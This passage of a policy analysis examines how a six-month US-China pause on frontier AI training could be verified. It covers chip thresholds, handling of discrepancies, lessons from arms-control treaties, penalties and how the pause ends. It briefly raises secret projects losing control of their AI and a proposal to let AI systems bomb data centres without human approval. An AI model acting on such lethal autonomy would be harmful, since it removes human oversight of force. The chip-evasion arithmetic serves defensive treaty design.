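The formula also assumes that every month gives inspectors a fresh chance of success, which is probably too optimistic. Some sites may be easy to find and others nearly impossible. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 20% chance of exposure each month and the other half have none. The average in the first month is still 10%, and after six months without a discovery, a 20% suspicion falls to 14% instead of 12%. After two years, however, it remains at 11%, compared with 2% under the simple formula. Finding nothing for that long mostly rules out the badly hidden sites, so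 inspectors would need a different kind of search to lower the suspicion much further.

### How much risk is tolerable?

The IAEA faces a similar problem because its inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material. Its "significant quantity", which allows for material lost in making a bomb, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, based on how long a government would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

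For a compute pause, the equivalent of a significant quantity could be the number of chips that can finish a forbidden run within the time inspectors need to find them:

significant quantity = FLOP of the forbidden run ÷ (FLOP per chip per day × days to detection)

One H100 does about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day. If the governments wanted to prevent a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the significant quantity would be 32,000 H100-equivalents if they expected to find a site within 90 days, or 16,000 if they expected to need the full 180 days. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, these numbers would be a tenth as large.

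The detection goal would have to be stricter for larger stockpiles. Quarterly checks might be adequate for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would take nine and a half months to finish the larger run, but they would be too slow for a site with 100,000, which would take 29 days. This suggests searching for the largest sites in the first weeks, before they could finish the run, and leaving smaller ones until later.

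In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA's figure for plutonium was too high because a skilled bomb-maker needed only about 1 kilogram. The agency kept its figure, which still gives inspectors a common standard. A threshold for chips would be more controversial and would also go out of date. A kilogram of plutonium is no more useful than it was in the 1990s, but with sixfold progress a threshold of 16,000 chips should fall to 6,600 after six months. The two countries could agree on a schedule of reductions when they sign the pause, to avoid renegotiating each time.

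Whether to accept the remaining risk is a political judgement. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, argued in 1988 that verification is effective if it can detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. By that standard, a small hidden stock may be tolerable. The hidden site would need nine and a half months to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but once the pause ended, a company with a million H100-equivalents could complete the same run in three days. The violator's lead might therefore be short, provided the other country still had its chips and engineers.

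This argument is much weaker if a government fears that a secret project will lose control of its AI or build one that rapidly improves itself, because being able to catch up would not prevent either. That government would need a much lower threshold, perhaps closer to the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips than to 16,000, and no known method of searching a whole country could enforce a limit that low.

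Each government also has to compare the risk of cheating with what the other would do without an agreement. In the example with a 20% prior that a hidden site exists and a 10% monthly chance of detection, there is about a 7% chance that a site with 10,000 H100s exists and finishes a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before it is detected, if the pause lasts long enough. Without a pause, China could train openly with four million H100-equivalents, 400 times as many, and finish the same run in less than a day.

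## Handling discrepancies, suspected violations and the end of the pause

Even if neither country cheats, inspectors who compare millions of chips with a register will find mismatches on many visits. The two governments should agree which mismatches matter before the first visit, because afterwards each would judge a proposed rule by which side it helped. Few proposals address this stage. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis when a violation is detected and list the response as an open question.

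### Sorting a discrepancy

Suppose the register for the example site lists 100,800 chips and inspectors can find only 99,792. There are four possible explanations for the missing 1,008:

| Explanation | What inspectors would expect to find | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Unlisted chips that match the missing entries | A corrected register, checked against the maker's records |
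| Ordinary loss | Repair entries, broken chips, police reports of theft | The remains, or a receipt from the repair depot |
| Honest difference over what counts | Agreement about the objects but not the number | A ruling on the definition |
| Diversion | No remains, altered records, dummies elsewhere on the site | The chips themselves, or proof of where they went |

A mistyped serial number is easy to recognise because inspectors find one listed chip missing and one unlisted chip present, while the total is still right. A shortfall of 1,008 chips therefore needs another explanation. Ordinary chip failure is plausible, since a 5% annual failure rate would account for more chips than that in three months. But the broken chips should then be in the locked cage, and an empty cage would count heavily against the host.

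A dispute over definitions can last for years without either side hiding anything. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, mentions Russia's complaint about American "conversion practices" under New START. The United States had altered some bombers and submarine launch tubes so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, then stopped counting them. Russia objected that it could not confirm the changes were irreversible. In a compute pause, a similar dispute could arise over gaming cards, or over Blackwells that one side counts as two chips each. A technical panel could settle the definition for both countries without blaming either.

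Inspectors can also create a discrepancy themselves, as Baker and colleagues describe, by overestimating how much computing a site has done. To leave no room for cheating, inspectors might assume that the chips run at 60% of peak speed. An honest operator who managed only 40% would be unable to account for a third of the supposed computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best speed achievable in practice and help the operator reach it.

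### From a recount to a formal dispute

A discrepancy that survives the first check could go through five steps, with the clock starting when inspectors report it:

1. **Recount, within 24 hours.** A different pair of inspectors counts the hall again while the host stops all movement of equipment.
2. **Records, within five days.** The host acknowledges the request within 36 hours, then produces repair logs, delivery records and an explanation.
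3. **Interviews, by day 8.** Inspectors question technicians, warehouse staff and engineers separately.
4. **Repeat visit, by day 12.** A new team opens a larger random sample of racks.
5. **Formal dispute, by day 21.** A joint commission meets by day 14 and issues its findings a week later.

The limits of 36 hours and five days come from the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues chose five days by halving the ten that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation, and they think even that may be too long.

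Baker and colleagues suggest that the host send a range of employees to be interviewed in a building that the inspectors have secured. If every employee stays equally long, the host can't tell who talked. Each employee could also check the part of the declaration that covers their own work, so even someone unaware of any cheating might notice a false entry. The interviews could still fail to expose cheating by a small, loyal team.

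Three weeks is acceptable for a small gap. The missing 1,008 Blackwells, equivalent to 2,520 H100s, could do about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time, or 2% of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run. But 100,000 missing H100-equivalents could do nearly three-quarters of the run in the same time, so a gap that large should go to the commission within a day or two.

No step in handling a discrepancy before the last one should need a vote. In the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection requires consensus in the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. An automatic right to a repeat visit would prevent such a block at declared sites.

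### How many innocent alarms to expect

The middle inspection schedule requires 960 visits a year across 240 large sites. If 2% of visits to honest sites ended with an unexplained gap, there would be about 19 false alarms a year. Even if the rate were 1%, the chance of a six-month pause passing without a false alarm would be less than 1%.

The governments can reduce the number by ignoring small gaps, but they will then miss more diversions. Suppose every site resembles the example site, and honest errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 chips. About two-thirds of honest counts are then within 300 of the declared number. Suppose also that a cheating host has removed 1,008 chips.

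| Gap that triggers an alarm | Innocent alarms a year | Chance of missing the diversion on one visit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chips | 152 | 1% |
| 600 chips | 22 | 9% |
| 900 chips | 1.3 | 36% |
| 1,200 chips | 0.03 | 74% |

If the alarm threshold were 600 chips and one of the 240 sites were cheating, inspectors would get about 22 false alarms and fewer than four real ones in a year. A government that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong about six times out of seven, and a few false accusations could wreck the agreement. If the threshold were 1,200 chips, the government would almost never accuse an honest host, but it would usually miss the cheating site.

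The repeat visit makes this trade-off much less severe. If a dispute requires a gap above 600 on two visits, innocent disputes fall to about one every two years, and the chance of missing the diversion rises only to 17%. Both figures are better than those for a single visit with an alarm at 900. The calculation assumes that the errors on the two visits are unrelated, but a site with bad bookkeeping would probably fail both times, so inspectors should check the records between visits.

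A host that knew the threshold could also remove 300 chips from each of 160 sites and rarely trigger an alarm at any of them. This would give it 48,000 Blackwells, equivalent to 120,000 H100s. But honest errors partly cancel when inspectors add up the gaps from all the sites, so the standard deviation of the total would be only about 3,800 chips. A shortfall of 48,000 would be unmistakable, so the treaty needs an alarm for the national total as well as for each site.

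### Three disputes over compliance

New START set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle doubts, and it was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It was due to meet in Cairo in November 2022 to discuss the stalled inspections, but Russia called the meeting off a day beforehand, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The Arms Control Association also reports that Moscow first described the meeting as postponed, then refused to reschedule it because of American policy on Ukraine. The US State Department (2025) said that Russia had failed to convene the commission since 2022. A compute pause agreement should therefore specify in advance the penalty for missing a meeting. For example, the other side could gain extra visits. Routine inspections should continue during any dispute.

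The dispute over the INF Treaty lasted longer. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty. It later said that the missile, the 9M729, had a range of 480 kilometres. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister, but American officials replied that a stationary display proved nothing about the missile's range. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August.

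Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists the development of a banned type of missile among the violations that the strongest verification systems detected. The treaty that banned the missile still collapsed after the violation was detected. Inspections had ended in 2001, and the two sides had not agreed on a test that would have settled the dispute. Negotiators of a pause should choose the decisive tests in advance, such as the timed calculation for a suspected dummy, and keep the right to run them for as long as the limits last.

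In Iraq, inspectors had the opposite problem, because they were looking for weapons that no longer existed. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991 and could not fully document the destruction. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported that an Iraqi air force document showed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped in the 1980s, while Iraq had declared 19,500 used. Blix called the other 6,500 unaccounted for, and warned the following month against concluding that they existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and a later American search found no stockpiles.

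The lesson is to treat missing records as a reason to search, never as proof of hidden weapons. This matters especially for China's smuggled chips, which are unlikely to have full paperwork. An amnesty for undocumented chips that are declared in the first weeks would help, as would a rule against destroying chips without inspectors present. But inspectors can't assume innocence either. Baker notes that Iraq had earlier come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to greatly strengthen the inspections.

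### Who decides, and would they act?

AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on a penalty called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres.

A critic of the AI Futures Project plan argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that it lacks procedures for settling disagreements before that point. An agreement is supposed to reduce what the parties settle by force. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms.

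One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar gives a clear sign of an attack, whereas a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree. The critic's argument is the stronger one for research rules. A short compute pause raises simpler questions, such as whether a chip is in its rack, and negotiators could write procedures for those.

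Another criticism is that leaders may explain away clear evidence. The plan's own account of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and officials who approve safety arguments because they want to believe them. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that even a leader who accepts the evidence may refuse to act on it, because destroying the other side's data centres means losing one's own. If the United States cheated, retaliation would also leave China with about a tenth of American computing power instead of half.

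Published defences of the plan rely more on incentives than on rules of conduct. *AI 2040* co-author Thomas Larsen, writing for AI Futures Project, acknowledges Davidson's concern and suggests studying a version that limits computing instead of research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another co-author, defends the choice of Mongolia and Canada on the grounds that the owners could not hold the sites and would probably destroy them as they left. Both sides would then fall back on reserves of chips agreed in advance. This makes the penalty easier to carry out but doesn't make a hesitant president more willing to begin it.

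To fix this, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. In the example where the alarm is set at 600 chips, such a system would have to correctly identify 22 false alarms a year.

### Responding to a confirmed violation

Governments will only use penalties that are proportionate to the violation. They should also distinguish a company that hid chips from its own government from a government that ordered the hiding. For the company, prosecution at home and the return of the chips might be enough.

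| Response | Effect on the violator | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More visits, seals and monitoring | Makes further cheating harder | Little punishment for what has already happened |
| Surrender of chips | Removes the gain and more | Needs the violator's co-operation |
| Chip export limits and other sanctions | Slows future growth | Little effect within six months |
| The other country resumes training | Reduces the violator's lead | Ends the pause |
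| Sabotage or military strikes | Stops the project directly | Could start a war |

The MIRI draft includes all of these except resumed training. It allows sabotage and strikes only as a last resort against the development of superintelligence and requires a public statement of the target and the conditions for stopping.

Surrendering chips is probably the most useful penalty for a short pause, but the number has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If that chance is *p*, and a hidden chip is worth as much to its owner as a declared one, the violator must expect to lose at least

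(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

declared chips for each hidden one, in addition to the hidden chip itself. That is 2.3 chips if the chance of detection is 30%, and nine if it is 10%. The true figure should be higher, since a chip that can train secretly during a pause is worth more than one that can't.

Restricting exports of advanced chips is mainly an option for the United States. China would have to respond with something else, such as the limits on rare earths that it imposed in 2025. Both governments could resume training, and each would threaten to do so. The threat is credible because a large company could match a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within days of restarting. But resuming training is a poor response to a few hundred missing chips, because it would also hurt a government that wanted the pause.

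### Ending the pause

None of the treaties surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is fulfilled. The exit terms in most of them cover only how a single country may leave. Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse.

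A six-month pause would more likely end on a fixed date. Finke rates a fixed date highly for ease of verification but poorly for accuracy, because it may arrive before AI is any safer. Conditions tied to safety are more accurate but harder to verify. An expert council might disagree with the governments about which risks matter, and if the pause were to end after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause one.

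AI companies can also use the last months before a fixed end date to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of battleships and required two years' notice of withdrawal. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was designing the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the limit, before the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. AI companies could likewise have their data, code and cabling ready to use as soon as a pause ends.

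If both countries resumed at that hour without limits, the one with more chips would gain most. Suppose a leading developer in each country controls a tenth of the extrapolated national stock, or 3.2 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 400,000 in China. The time each would need is:

| First run after the pause | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1 day | 7 days |
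| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 9 days | 72 days |

China would therefore have reason to prefer the gradual increases that Finke envisages. If the cap for the first month were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the American developer would finish its first run only six days ahead, compared with two months ahead for a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Washington might see a long series of caps as a way to help China catch up, so the original deal would have to include the timetable.

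A country that had cheated should resume later than the other, but a delay just long enough for the other to match its secret training would be short. The American developer could match six months of training on 10,000 hidden H100s in less than a day. The violator might have learned more from its secret experiments than from the final run, so the delay would have to be longer to allow for that possibility.

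Chips and methods accumulate during a pause, so its end becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Davidson calls them "dry tinder". Under Plan A, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and Forethought calculates that a breakdown then would make an intelligence explosion about 25 times as fast. By the same relationship, a six-month pause in which the world's stock of chips grew by half would make it only about a third faster, before counting any improvement in methods.

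Early withdrawal needs its own rules. New START requires three months' notice, an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), requires six, and the MIRI draft requires 12. Finke recommends four, roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. In a six-month pause, even four months would be too long to be useful, because a government that wanted to leave could often just wait for the pause to end. Thirty days might be enough for the other side to prepare. The MIRI draft would also make a departing country give up or disable its large clusters, which neither the US nor China seems likely to accept.

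Inspectors should stay after training resumes, at least until the last cap is lifted. If they left earlier, neither country could check that the other was keeping to the gradual increases, and any later pause would need a new baseline, which would take months to check. When the START treaty expired in December 2009, the United States and Russia had no replacement ready and went without treaty inspections for more than a year. A short agreement to keep the chip register and a reduced number of visits would prevent a similar gap, and it could take effect automatically when the pause ended.
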